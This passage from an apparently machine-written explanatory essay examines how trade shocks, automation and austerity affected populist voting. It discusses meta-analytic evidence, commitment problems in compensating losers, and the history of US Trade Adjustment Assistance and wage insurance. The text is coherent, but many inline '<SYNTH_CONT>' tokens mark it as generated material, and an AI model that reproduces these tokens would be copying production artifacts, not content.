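People who have lost out may also stop voting. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, measured exposure to robots and to Chinese imports in the same places between 2000 and 2016. Both reduced household income by similar amounts. But a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered turnout in presidential elections by about 1 percentage point. Exposure to imports had no effect on presidential turnout and raised turnout in elections to the House of Representatives. The researchers estimate that robots reduced the number of voters in presidential elections by about a million over eight years.

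The fall in turnout was concentrated among the people most at risk of automation. To find out why, Chugunova and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people considered layoffs caused by either automation or import competition. Participants thought the two equally important, but they saw the layoffs from automation as more inevitable. They also thought the federal government was less able to do anything about those layoffs, a belief that gives people less reason to vote.

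Lower turnout among Democrats may also account for some of the apparent swing to Trump. Suppose a county splits 500 to 500, and four years later 40 of the Democrats stay at home. The Republican share rises from 50% to about 52%, even though nobody has switched parties. Researchers cannot distinguish this from voters switching parties using county results alone.

### Why voters blamed trade and immigration

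In a June 2016 speech at a metal-recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, Trump said politicians had been "moving our jobs, our wealth and our factories to Mexico and overseas." The long passage of the speech quoted in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) does not mention machines. Frey and colleagues observe that Trump barely mentioned technology during the campaign and promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had long since replaced.

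Trump campaigned more in areas with greater exposure to robots. Petrova and colleagues found that one standard deviation more exposure led to about 0.8 extra Trump visits to an area in October 2016 and about 0.5 in November, though the October estimate is imprecise. Clinton's visits show no such pattern. The data cover only one election, and Michigan both had many robots and was closely fought, so Trump may simply have been looking for winnable votes.

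Petrova and colleagues also examined how members of the House voted in 2016. Nationwide, robot exposure had no average effect on how conservatively they voted. In areas with a lot of manufacturing, members from more exposed places voted slightly more conservatively, by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Politicians seem to have changed how they voted less than they changed where they campaigned.

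One explanation is that voters did not know what had caused their job losses. To a household, the effects of a robot and of a foreign factory are hard to tell apart. Anelli and colleagues cite work by Di Tella and Rodrik showing that people prefer trade protection as a response to job losses even when the cause is technology or weak demand. They also cite an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which participants who had to propose layoffs chose to dismiss more immigrants when the company was replacing workers with machines than when it was "restructuring".

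But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Frey and colleagues report a 2014 survey of Americans of prime working age without a job, in which 35% said that technology replacing jobs was one reason they weren't working, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. In a 2017 survey, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper than people. Many voters had noticed automation and were ready to restrict it, yet no major candidate ran on doing so.

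Politicians had reasons to talk about trade and immigration rather than automation. A tariff or a border wall is a visible government action, whereas the experiment on layoffs suggests that voters doubt a government can do much about machines. Chugunova and colleagues found the same bias in political advertising. Regions exposed to robots received fewer and cheaper campaign ads, and those ads were more likely to deal with unemployment caused by trade and less likely to mention social security.

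Some Trump voters, like some voters for Europe's protectionist parties, may have been voting against the status quo. In the 2016 exit polls, 82% of voters who cared most about whether a candidate could bring change chose Trump, and 14% chose Clinton. Those Trump voters could have included people who knew that a robot had replaced them.

Job losses from automation can strengthen a political movement that never mentions automation. If AI leads an insurance company to stop hiring clerks, the people it would have hired may support a party that talks mostly about immigration. Polls about AI and searches of party programmes for hostility to AI would both miss this effect. Tougher border controls would not bring the clerks' jobs back, so the losses could keep adding to the movement's support after it had won.

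Voters who blame foreigners for job losses are also unlikely to demand compensation from the profits of firms that automate. Colantone, in Bocconi University's account of the research, sees a hopeful difference between automation and import competition. Import competition drove whole industrial districts into decline, but firms that install robots tend to be successful, and their profits could in principle pay for redistribution and for rebuilding regional economies.

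## How much of the populist vote economic loss explains

The studies of imports and robots each examine one kind of loss. Only one *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of many others, has pooled the causal research on economic loss and populism. It covers 36 studies and 144 estimates. The losses range from import competition and automation to cuts in public spending, bank failures and foreign-currency debts that suddenly became more expensive. All 36 studies report that economic insecurity increased support for populists, and several attribute about a third of a recent surge in the populist vote to it.

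### What "a third of the surge" means

The figure covers only the increase in the populist vote, not the support that populists already had. Suppose a party rises from 10% of the vote to 22%. If economic loss explains a third of that increase, it explains 4 of the 12 extra points, which is less than a fifth of the party's total vote.

The one-third figure also came up repeatedly in separate studies and is not an average across all 36. The studies measured losses and votes too differently for an average to mean much.

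Causes can overlap, so culture does not necessarily explain the other two thirds. Suppose a factory closure wins votes for a party only in places that were already hostile to immigrants. The party needs both the closure and the hostility to gain those votes, so each cause explains the whole increase and the two shares add up to 200%.

Regional results are also difficult to turn into a national figure. Suppose trade closes factories in one region, where the populist vote rises by 3 points, and brings export orders to another of equal size, where it falls by 3 points. The two changes differ by 6 points, although the national vote stays the same. Anyone who uses that difference to explain a national surge has to assume how the less exposed region would have voted without the shock.

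### Missing studies and mixed results

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. A small study has to find a large effect for the result to count as statistically significant, so if small studies report larger effects than big ones, some small studies with weak results have probably gone unpublished. The meta-analysis tested for this by fitting a line through the estimates:

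reported effect = α₀ + α₁ × standard error

If α₁ is above zero, less precise studies report larger effects, which suggests publication bias. α₀ is the effect expected from a perfectly precise study. The test found clear signs of bias. Correcting for it reduced the average effect from 0.058 to 0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the corrected effect was still distinguishable from zero.

That is a reduction of more than 70%, as the blog post *Does economic hardship really explain populism?* points out, but it doesn't lower the estimate of "a third" to "a tenth", because the scale measures how closely insecurity and populism move together, not how many votes changed. Selective reporting may also explain only part of the pattern. Surveys of individuals have many more observations than studies of regions, and individual votes are harder to predict than regional totals, so large datasets would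 tend to show weaker correlations even if no results had been hidden.

The individual estimates agree less than the 36 studies do. Of the 144 estimates, 96 show a significant increase in populism, 41 show no clear effect and 7 show a significant decrease. For import competition, 28 of 47 estimates show an increase. The estimates for public spending cuts and for people's own sense of hardship are more consistent. But the blog post warns that people who feel the economy is failing may be reacting to the news or to their party's view of the economy, so a link between this feeling and populism is weak evidence that actual losses cause populism.

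### Evidence of little or no effect

A comparison of 33 European countries between 1980 and 2017 found that populist parties, whether left or right, did not grow most in the countries that opened up most to globalisation. Membership of the European Union, however, was associated with a right-wing populist vote about 4 to 6 percentage points higher. The finding on openness is a serious problem for the broad claim that economic openness as such produced Europe's populist parties. It does not refute the regional studies, because 33 countries allow few comparisons and a country whose exports are booming also counts as more globalised.

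In *Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote*, Hertling and Bisbee (2023) tracked the same Americans through surveys in 2011, 2016 and 2020. They located layoffs using applications to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme begun in 1962 that gives income support and retraining to workers certified as having lost jobs to trade. Such layoffs within 200 miles over the previous four months reduced support for expanding trade by about 3 percentage points but had almost no effect on how people voted for president.

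Hertling and Bisbee conclude that people mostly choose a party first and then adopt its view of trade. Between 2012 and 2020, 86% of Democratic voters and 89% of Republican voters stayed with their party. Of those who opposed more trade in 2011, only 22% still did in 2020. People who had voted Republican in 2012 became more protectionist once Donald Trump campaigned against trade agreements.

This is weaker evidence against an economic effect than it first appears. A circle with a 200-mile radius is larger than Italy, so the study measures living within a few hours' drive of a layoff, not losing a job or living in a town that has lost its factory. The estimated effect on the Republican vote is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so the study could have missed an effect as small as the one-point presidential shift that Autor and colleagues found. Layoffs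 that were closer and more recent were associated with a somewhat higher Republican vote.

The newer *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) looks at layoffs of every kind. US law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. The study collected about 85,000 of these notices and compared counties where employers had announced large layoffs with counties in the same state that had similar politics and unemployment but no such announcement. The median case involved 206 workers, or 1.1% of the county's labour force.

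In the elections that followed, the margin between the parties moved 0.50 percentage points towards the Democrats, measured as a share of all citizens of voting age. Republican votes fell by 0.32 points and Democratic votes rose by 0.18. In a county of average size, this amounts to about 300 votes. The layoffs had no detectable effect on which party won, and voters did not clearly punish incumbents. The results were similar for layoffs outside manufacturing alone.

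Few people seem to have switched parties. In survey data, turnout after a layoff announcement was 4.2 percentage points lower among people who leaned Republican, relative to those who leaned Democratic. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues suggest that layoffs make people worry about economic protection. This would give Democrats a reason to vote, while some Republicans, torn between this worry and their party, would stay home. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

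The study holds local unemployment and income constant, so it measures the effect of a layoff announcement beyond that of a county's general economic condition. One layoff is also a smaller event than the loss of a town's main industry. Even so, the direction of the effect counts against the expectation that job losses help the populist right. It also differs from a Swedish study, cited by Hernandez Martinez and colleagues, in which layoff notices shifted support to the right.

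### Explaining a rise and explaining a total

Researchers still disagree deeply about whether economics or culture started the populist wave, as Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* (2025) notes. They disagree partly because they ask different questions.

In *Economic causes of populism*, Margalit distinguishes between what decides an election and what explains most of the votes. Globalisation may have tipped the Brexit referendum by shifting a few percentage points, but that shift explains little of the 52% vote to leave. Margalit argues that economists have overstated how much of the populist vote economic insecurity explains.

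Rodrik argues that a sudden economic shock is a more likely cause of the rise in populist support than culture, which changes slowly, because "a constant cannot explain a change". In a survey of the 2016 US election, worry about money did not predict a vote for Trump once Rodrik accounted for racial attitudes, social class and demographic traits, whereas hostility to racial equality predicted it strongly. But worry about money did predict switching from Barack Obama in 2012 to Trump in 2016. Only 154 of the 1,245 Trump voters in the survey, or about one in eight, had switched in this way. They were also more hostile to racial equality than other Obama voters, so even the switch was not purely economic.

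Rodrik's principle is sound, but it doesn't rule out culture as a cause of the rise, because culture changes. Margalit points to growing ethnic diversity, the spread of higher education and the move to cities, which have left many older and more conservative people feeling that they are losing status. A stable attitude can also start to affect votes when a party appeals to it. Opinion on trade stayed fairly steady while protectionist parties grew, and *The Backlash Against Globalization* (Walter, 2021) reports the same of opinion on globalisation more broadly, in 15 countries surveyed between 1995 and 2013. Radical-right and Eurosceptic parties gave people who had long disliked globalisation a way to vote against it.

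Cultural backlash has occurred without economic loss. Rodrik describes a study by Marco Tabellini, which found that American cities that received more immigrants between 1910 and 1930 elected more conservative representatives, even though immigration raised employment there. The hostility was mainly towards Catholics and Jews, although Protestant immigrants would have had the same economic effect.

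Economic loss can also look like a cultural grievance. In another study that Rodrik reviews, Americans in areas hit harder by Chinese imports became more hostile to Muslims, who are too small a share of the workforce to have taken many local jobs. Margalit (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, warns that the influence can run the other way, since disliking social change can make people gloomier about the economy. This is a good objection to studies that ask people how insecure they feel, but a weaker one to the trade studies, because Americans' dislike of social change did not cause the rise in Chinese productivity that drove the imports.

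The evidence indicates that economic loss caused a substantial part of the rise in populist voting in some places, though probably less than the published studies suggest. It accounts for only a small part of populists' total support.

### Why losers may not ask for redistribution

Two theories address why people who lose from trade seldom turn to parties that promise to share the gains. In both, economic change can alter a person's sense of belonging.

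In the model of Grossman and Helpman (2021), in *Identity Politics and Trade Policy*, people take pride in belonging to a prosperous group but feel uncomfortable if its typical member is very different from them. In simplified form, a worker's benefit from identifying with the whole nation is

a × average living standard − b × (average living standard − worker's own living standard)²

Let a and b both equal 1. If the national average is 12 and the worker's living standard is 10, the benefit is 12 − 4 = 8, and the worker identifies with the nation. If globalisation then raises the average to 13 and lowers the worker's living standard to 9, the benefit falls to 13 − 16 = −3, and the worker identifies only with the working class.

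In this model a tariff raises less-skilled workers' pay but makes the country as a whole poorer. Workers who take pride in national prosperity have a reason to oppose it, and they lose that reason when they stop identifying with the nation. The tariff then jumps, provided the elite is a small enough part of the population. This condition matters because workers who still identify with the nation also have a reason to want a tariff, since it narrows the gap between themselves and the average. The model may explain why protectionism can return abruptly after years of gradual change, but it can't explain why workers would prefer a tariff to a cheque, because a tariff is the only policy it includes.

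*Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict* (Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini, 2021) offers a theory of how an economic loss can lead some voters to want less redistribution. In this theory, voters belong to both an economic class and a cultural group. They identify with whichever matters more in current political conflict, and their beliefs move towards that group's stereotype. For example, a socially conservative factory worker who would benefit from higher taxes on the rich identifies with the working class while politics is mainly about class, and strongly favours such taxes. If politics comes to be mainly about culture, the same worker identifies as a conservative, cares more about immigration and wants less redistribution. An economic shock can trigger this switch if it mainly hurts conservatives, because the cultural divide then also separates many losers from winners.

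Gennaioli and Tabellini (2025), in *Presidential address*, add that parties have an incentive to spread these stereotypes. They report that after the China shock, surveys and speeches in Congress showed more conflict over culture and less over redistribution. This fits the theory, but also the simpler explanation that voters no longer believed politicians who promised to redistribute.

Voters' support for import protection also depends on what they believe caused a job loss. In an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik, participants read a news story about a factory that might close, with 900 jobs at risk. When the story blamed automation or a fall in demand, the share who wanted import protection rose by about 5 percentage points. The increase was more than twice as large when the company was moving the work to France, and four times as large when it was moving the work to Cambodia. Support for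 payments to the workers fell in both offshoring cases. The additional support for protection in the Cambodia case came mainly from Trump supporters, which suggests that cultural distance affected what people wanted the government to do.

### Can anyone predict the direction of a backlash?

Right-wing populists have benefited more often than left-wing populists. In the meta-analysis, 65% of the estimates for right-wing populism show a significant increase in support, compared with 40% for left-wing populism, although only 15 estimates concern the left.

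There are many exceptions. In Italy, people harmed by trade moved from the radical right to the Five Star Movement, a populist party outside the usual left–right division, once they could vote for it. In Brazil, insecurity at work made men more likely to vote for Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing populist, and women less likely. In Poland, the Swiss franc jumped in value in 2015, which hurt people with mortgages in francs. Many of them who had supported the government switched to Law and Justice, a right-wing nationalist party, because it had promised to make the banks bear more of the cost.

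The size of an economic loss is a poor predictor of which party will gain votes from it. A forecaster would also need to know which groups had lost, whom they blamed and what the parties were offering them. If the losers are mostly socially conservative and a party on the right blames foreigners, that party will probably gain. But parties can change their message during a campaign, as the Republicans did on trade in 2016, so forecasters working years in advance can predict the risk of a backlash better than its direction.

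## Why promised compensation goes unpaid

Voters who lost from trade and automation seldom turned to parties that promised to share the gains, perhaps because they did not believe the promise. They had some reason to doubt it, because such promises involve a *commitment problem*: a government may offer compensation to win agreement to a change, then have nothing to gain by paying once the change has happened.

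### The promise as a sequence of moves

The hypothetical reform described earlier brings its winners 100 and costs its losers 40. Suppose the losers can block it beforehand, but nobody can undo it afterwards. The winners offer the losers 50 in return for agreement. If the losers accept, the winners decide whether to pay only after the reform has gone ahead.

| Outcome | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
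| Losers block the reform | 0 | 0 |
| Losers accept and winners pay | 50 | 10 |
| Losers accept and winners do not pay | 100 | −40 |

The winners decide whether to pay after they have already gained 100. Paying would leave them with 50, so they don't pay. Losers who see this coming compare a loss of 40 with no change, and block the reform. Both sides gain nothing, although both would have preferred the outcome in the middle row. A bigger offer doesn't help, because the winners would save even more by breaking it. A sincere promise doesn't help much either, since a later government with other priorities may decide whether to pay.

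Paying the losers in advance removes the risk that promised compensation goes unpaid, but they could take the money and block the reform anyway. A neutral party can prevent that by holding the money until the reform takes effect. The winners still have to find the money before they have made their gains, which is easier for a government that can borrow cheaply.

The promise can also be credible if the losers have the power to reverse the reform. If they can do so without losing anything themselves, winners who refuse to pay end up with 0 instead of 100. The winners do better to pay and keep 50, so the losers can safely agree to the reform.

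But reversal usually costs something, because factories have closed and people have moved. Suppose it costs the losers 10. They would still rather reverse the reform and lose 10 than go unpaid and lose 40, so their threat is credible. But if the winners can choose how much to pay, they need to offer only a little over 30. That leaves the losers slightly better off than if they reversed the reform, but almost 10 worse off than if they had never agreed to it. Foreseeing this, they block the reform after all. If reversal costs them more than 40, they cannot credibly threaten to reverse the reform.

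Winners have another reason to pay if they will need the losers' agreement again. Suppose the same groups face a similar reform every year. Winners who break their promise gain an extra 50 now but lose 50 in each later year, because nobody trusts them again. The promise becomes less reliable when the winners have few reforms left to pass.

Governments can break promises to compensate the losers from a reform because some losers trust them and others are too weak to block it. Many opponents of NAFTA, for example, expected it to cost jobs, and it passed anyway. If losers could always foresee the outcome and block the reform, governments would never break a promise to them.

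### How losers lose their influence

The power to reverse a change may also fade after the change takes effect. Davis (2019) argues in *Protection as a Commitment Problem* that this happens when a country opens to trade. An industry that competes with imports shrinks, so its lobby has fewer members and less money. The firms that survive tend to be those that oppose trade least, while exporters grow and lobby harder to keep trade open.

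Workers who leave the industry also become harder to organise. A former steelworker who now drives a delivery van works in an industry that gains nothing by defending payments to former steelworkers. A government can also compensate some former workers and not others, whereas a tariff protects everyone in an industry. Those who have found new jobs may soon want different things from those who have not.

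This helps explain why threatened industries lobby for tariffs, which are a wasteful way to support anyone's income. In principle, a government could drop the tariff, pay the industry's workers more than the tariff was worth to them and still have money left over. But a tariff keeps the industry alive, which preserves the lobby that defends the tariff. A subsidy that kept the industry at its old size would also preserve its lobby, but it would forgo most of the gains from trade, which come from moving people and equipment into other work.

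Davis accepts that compensation can work in some cases. Industries may settle for it if they expect to keep most of their influence, or if a tariff would be hard to get, as when carmakers lobby against tariffs on the steel they buy. The state must also be able to raise and distribute the money. According to the theory, governments partly retreated from the postwar welfare bargain in the 1980s because the groups it compensated had become weaker, so there was less reason to keep paying them.

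### Voters who do not know whether they will lose

The discussion so far has assumed that the losers know who they are. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that a majority may reject a reform that would benefit most voters, simply because some voters do not know whether they will gain or lose.

In their example, a reform would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 voters $1 each, for a total gain of $206. If everyone knew their own result, it would pass by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose that 49 voters know they will gain, while the other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. The average result for a member of this uncertain group is

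(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 ≈ −0.76 dollars.

All 51 vote against the reform, and it fails. But if a government imposed it anyway, two members of the uncertain group would learn that they had gained, and 51 voters would want to keep it. Votes held before and after the reform would give opposite results, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Paying each loser $2 would cost $98 out of gains of $255 and leave every voter better off. But after the reform, the 51 winners are a majority and can vote to stop the payments. Voters in the uncertain group can foresee this, so the promise of compensation may not win them over. Even people who would never lose anything may therefore oppose a change, because they cannot count on help if they turn out to be among the losers.

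### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the votes it bought

The United States has tested such a promise for sixty years. In January 1962 President John F. Kennedy proposed cutting tariffs and helping the workers who would lose their jobs as a result. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) that year. The original rules required workers to show that a tariff concession was the main reason imports had risen, and the government approved no workers' petition until 1969.

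Congress loosened the rules in 1974. Kim (2021), in *Bureaucratic Behavior in the Political Economy of Trade*, puts the total since then at about 5.35 million workers and $32.5 billion, or roughly $6,000 per worker.

To get help, at least three workers, or a union, employer or state agency acting for them, had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator in Washington then checked whether imports or a move abroad had contributed to the layoffs. If the department certified the group, each worker applied separately for benefits, mainly retraining and extended unemployment pay. Under the 2002 rules, this pay could last up to 130 weeks, but workers had to be in training to receive it for the later weeks.

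Members of Congress seem to have treated Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as a concession needed to pass trade agreements. Rickard (2015) found in *Compensating the losers* that, in votes between 1980 and 2004, members who represented relatively more exporters were more likely to support spending on TAA. Exporters had little need for the benefits themselves but a clear interest in keeping trade open.

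Lake and Millimet (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution and the Political Viability of Free Trade*, studied more than 4,600 votes in the House of Representatives on 11 trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. For each district, they estimated how generous Trade Adjustment Assistance benefits would be and how likely local workers were to qualify, based on which industries had been certified before. When both measures were one standard deviation higher, a representative of a typical district was about 3 percentage points more likely to vote for an agreement.

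That is a small effect, but some of these votes were very close. The agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic passed by two votes, and Lake and Millimet calculate that it would have failed if both measures had been about a quarter of a standard deviation lower everywhere. The agreement with Bahrain passed by 327 to 95 and would have passed after almost any reduction in them. So the promise of compensation probably helped pass some trade deals. Union leaders supported TAA but saw that it sped up trade deals, and they sometimes called it "burial insurance".

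### How little reached the places that lost

When Chinese imports surged, the affected areas received much more public money through disability and retirement benefits than through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in 2013 that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, a commuting zone received $8 more per resident in disability benefits and only 23 cents more in TAA. Most people who go onto disability benefits stay on them for life, so the money replaced some income but seldom helped anyone return to work.

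The 23-cent estimate is probably too low. The government reports TAA spending by state, and the 2013 study divided it among local areas in proportion to their unemployment benefits. But workers had to petition for TAA, while unemployment benefits are paid more or less automatically. Kim and Pelc, in *Who Gets Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, instead divided the money according to 36,646 petitions, and their comparable estimate was 40 cents. Even by that estimate, disability benefits brought in 20 times as much as TAA.

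Petitions also did not keep pace with rising imports. From the 1990s to the 2000s, the number of workers covered by petitions fell in 43% of commuting zones, although imports per worker rose in most of them. In 2012 the department certified 85.5% of the petitions it ruled on, covering about 81,000 workers, but fewer than half of eligible workers took up the benefits.

Uptake was low partly because many people had never heard of the programme. Some workers enrolled in other retraining without realising that TAA might have paid them an income while they studied. Kim and Pelc suspected that local politicians affected uptake, because a representative who favours TAA may publicise it and help with a petition, while one who calls it "bloated, wasteful, and unsuccessful", as Doug Lamborn of Colorado did, probably won't.

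Kim and Pelc used votes on four Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) bills to classify House members as for or against the programme. For the same level of Chinese imports, there were about 6.5% more petitions from areas whose representatives favoured TAA. The difference appeared even between districts in the same commuting zone, although it shrank by about half after accounting for year-to-year changes. It was clearest for petitions that workers filed themselves and absent for those from unions and companies, which probably already knew about TAA. If Kim and Pelc are right, fewer people apply when their representatives dismiss the programme as useless, which makes it less useful.

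Slow decisions caused further harm. The law gave the department 40 days to rule on a petition, but it took an average of 153 days in 2009, during the recession (Balcazar and Lee, 2025, *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*). The office had only 20 to 30 investigators, and some were much slower than others. Long delays were avoidable, since the department had cut its average from 107 days in 2002 to 38 in 2003.

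The outcome also depended on who was president. Kim (2024), in *How Bureaucrats Represent Economic Interests*, examined investigators' behavior over their careers and found that those who did not yet have permanent posts certified fewer petitions, and took longer over them, under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. Investigators with permanent posts showed no such pattern. Insecure officials weakened the promise without any repeal by adjusting to what they thought the new administration wanted.

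Part of the problem is that TAA required proof of why each group had lost its jobs. Gathering that proof takes time and skilled staff, and the requirement excludes people who lose similar jobs for other reasons, such as automation. A programme that copied TAA for workers who lose jobs to AI would face the same problems.

### Retraining and wage insurance

Dolfin and Schochet's official evaluation of TAA, completed in 2012, found that the programme cost society more than it returned. It compared participants with similar people who received ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants spent a long time in training when they could have been earning, and the study followed them for only about four years. The evaluators added that TAA would be worth its cost if it made trade agreements even modestly easier to pass. This may well be true, but it doesn't help a worker whose new certificate did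 not lead to a job.

Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) reports a much more favourable result. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and workers could not choose who handled theirs, so comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict investigators is close to a random experiment. Workers who gained access to TAA because their investigator was lenient earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

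This is the more convincing design, because the official evaluation may have compared TAA participants with people who had better prospects to begin with. But it shows the effect only for workers whose cases one investigator would have approved and another rejected. It also doesn't show that retraining suits most people who lose factory jobs. The Progressive Policy Institute reports that recipients had a median age of 51 and that half had no education beyond high school. Someone who takes a two-year course at that age has fewer years left to earn back its cost.

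From 2002, TAA offered some older workers an alternative called *wage insurance*, which covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one. Under the early rules, a worker over 50 who took a new job within 26 weeks at less than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who had earned $40,000 and now earned $32,000 would get $4,000 a year. To qualify, the worker had to give up TAA training.

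*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit to compare workers just too young to qualify with workers just old enough. Those eligible for wage insurance were more likely to have a job in the first years after their layoff, and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers calculate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

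That makes wage insurance look like better value than retraining, but the evidence for it comes from people around the age of 50, and the payment helps only those who can find another job. In a town where the main employer has closed, or an occupation that is disappearing everywhere, there may be no new wage to top up. A two-year payment also can't make up for a pay cut that lasts until retirement.

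### The end of new certifications

Congress set an end date for TAA when it renewed the programme in 2015. Narrower eligibility rules returned in July 2021, and the programme stopped certifying new groups of workers on 1 July 2022, although those already certified could keep their benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) reports only 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023. In September 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor was still refusing new petitions.

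Efforts to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance have not got far. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), introduced in the House in March 2026, had 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan. A Senate bill would extend the workers' programme to the end of 2031. In October 2026 four Democratic senators proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, which would instead reform unemployment benefits generally and add a "transition wage" for people who retrain.

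The end of TAA fits the commitment problem rather well. The tariff cuts that TAA helped to pass had no expiry date, while the compensation needed renewing every few years. The president's power to put trade agreements to a quick vote in Congress lapsed in July 2021, and a year later no major agreement was waiting for approval, so supporters of trade no longer needed the votes that TAA had helped to win. One case cannot prove the theory, though, and many members of Congress also opposed the programme because they thought it wasted money.

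### Did paying the losers win votes?

If compensation reliably won elections, politicians would have a reason to pay it even without a deal to pass. Several studies suggest that TAA softened the political reaction to job losses. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) found that voters punished the sitting president more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially when a company had moved the work abroad. But between 2000 and 2004 the punishment was milder in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers for TAA.

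TAA also seems to have reduced demand for tariffs. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* (Kim and Pelc) found that counties with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for protection from imports than other counties with similar exposure to trade. The same was true within the steel industry, which asks for protection unusually often. *Trump and trade* (Ritchie and You, 2021) found that Donald Trump had less support in 2016 in places with more TAA benefits.

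These results call for some caution because places that received more TAA differed politically from places that received less, as Kim and Pelc's work on petitions shows. A district with an active union and a representative who supports TAA will probably file more petitions, and it may also be less inclined to vote for Trump for reasons unrelated to TAA. Both studies of petitions and protection try to account for such differences but may miss some.

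Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, argue that compensation can also lose a government votes. In their theory, voters are unsure how harmful trade is and look for evidence in what politicians do. A politician who is committed to trade offers compensation only when the damage is serious enough to need it, so voters who see an offer conclude that trade is more harmful than they had thought.

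How much compensation alarms people depends on what they already know about the harm from trade. Suppose a politician pays compensation in 90% of places where trade is doing serious harm and in 10% of places where it isn't. Residents of a town with no closures might think there is a 20% chance of serious harm, and should raise that to about 69% when they hear about the payments. Residents of a town where several factories have already shut might start at 90% and should move only to about 99%, so the payments help them without alarming them much.

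To test this, Kim and Gulotty used the fact that some of the senior officials who signed off on petitions approved them more readily than others. Kim's dissertation gives figures from a 2021 version of the analysis, which covered the 2008 presidential election, when the Republicans held the White House. A 10-point rise in the approval rate lowered the Republican share of the vote by about 3.8 points in counties with little exposure to Chinese imports, but raised it by about 1.1 points in heavily exposed counties.

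The first of these numbers is hard to take at face value. The department ruled on about 9,000 petitions between the 2004 and 2008 elections, or roughly a dozen per commuting zone, so a 10-point rise means about one more approved petition in an average zone. One approval seems unlikely to have moved nearly 4% of the vote, since Autor and colleagues estimate that the whole China shock shifted the presidential vote by about one point.

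The finding also changed between versions. In an earlier draft, *Importing Threat* (Kim and Gulotty, 2019), the backlash appeared in hard-hit areas and hurt Democrats. The two versions may be statistically consistent, since a loss for Democrats in those areas is also a gain for Republicans. But the earlier draft presented the result as punishment for compensation, and the later one presented it as a reward. Because the same kind of result can support either interpretation, the evidence for the theory is weaker than a single version suggests.

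These studies disagree mainly about places with few visible job losses. Margalit measured how compensation changed the reaction to jobs that a place had already lost to trade, and Kim and Gulotty agree that it helps the governing party where losses are heavy. Fear of trade isn't the only possible explanation for Kim and Gulotty's result in places with few visible losses. Kim and Pelc found that successful petitions helped Democratic candidates, so some voters in 2008 may have credited TAA to the party that had always supported it, but that would not explain the Republican gain in hard-hit counties.

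How the government delivers compensation may matter as much as whether it offers any. Balcazar and Lee found that Trump's 2016 vote share rose more in counties whose petitions for compensation had gone to slow investigators. The effect was larger where unions were strong, probably because union members told each other about the delays. In surveys, union members in these places also became less trusting of the government, while other residents did not. Waiting months for promised help may make people angrier than they were when they lost their jobs.

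Politicians therefore have a reason to delay programs like Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), even though waiting is worse for workers. The benefits may win votes where many people have already lost their jobs, but offering them before the damage is obvious may alarm people who had not been worried. Ordinary unemployment insurance and other general welfare benefits may avoid some of this problem, because they are available whatever the cause of a job loss and so don't draw attention to trade.

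## Whether compensation reduces populist voting

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached so few people that it is a poor test of whether compensation makes voters less angry. The evidence from larger programmes is better, but mixed. Cutting benefits seems to drive people towards populists, but giving people money only sometimes wins them back. Tariffs, meanwhile, won votes in the United States even though they brought no measurable gain in jobs or pay.

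### British benefit cuts and Brexit

In 2010 a new Conservative-led government in Britain began cutting public spending. Over the next few years, real spending on welfare and social protection fell by about 16% per person. Fetzer (2019) argues in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* that without these cuts Britain could have voted to remain in the European Union.

Poor areas lost the most, because more people there received benefits. According to figures that Fetzer uses, the welfare reforms cost the average working-age adult about £440 a year, but £914 in the seaside town of Blackpool and £177 in the City of London.

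Fetzer compared how the vote for the UK Independence Party (UKIP) changed in districts hit hard by the cuts and in districts hit lightly, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If UKIP's share rises from 5% to 15% in a hard-hit district and from 4% to 10% in a lightly hit one, the estimated effect of the cuts is the difference between the two rises, 4 points. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raised UKIP's vote equally everywhere and of any lasting difference between the districts.

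UKIP began to gain in the hard-hit districts only after the cuts took effect. In the 2018 working paper, Fetzer estimates that an average-sized cut added 3.6 percentage points to UKIP's share in the 2014 European elections, which the party won with 26.6% of the vote. His estimate for the last local elections before the referendum is 11.6 points.

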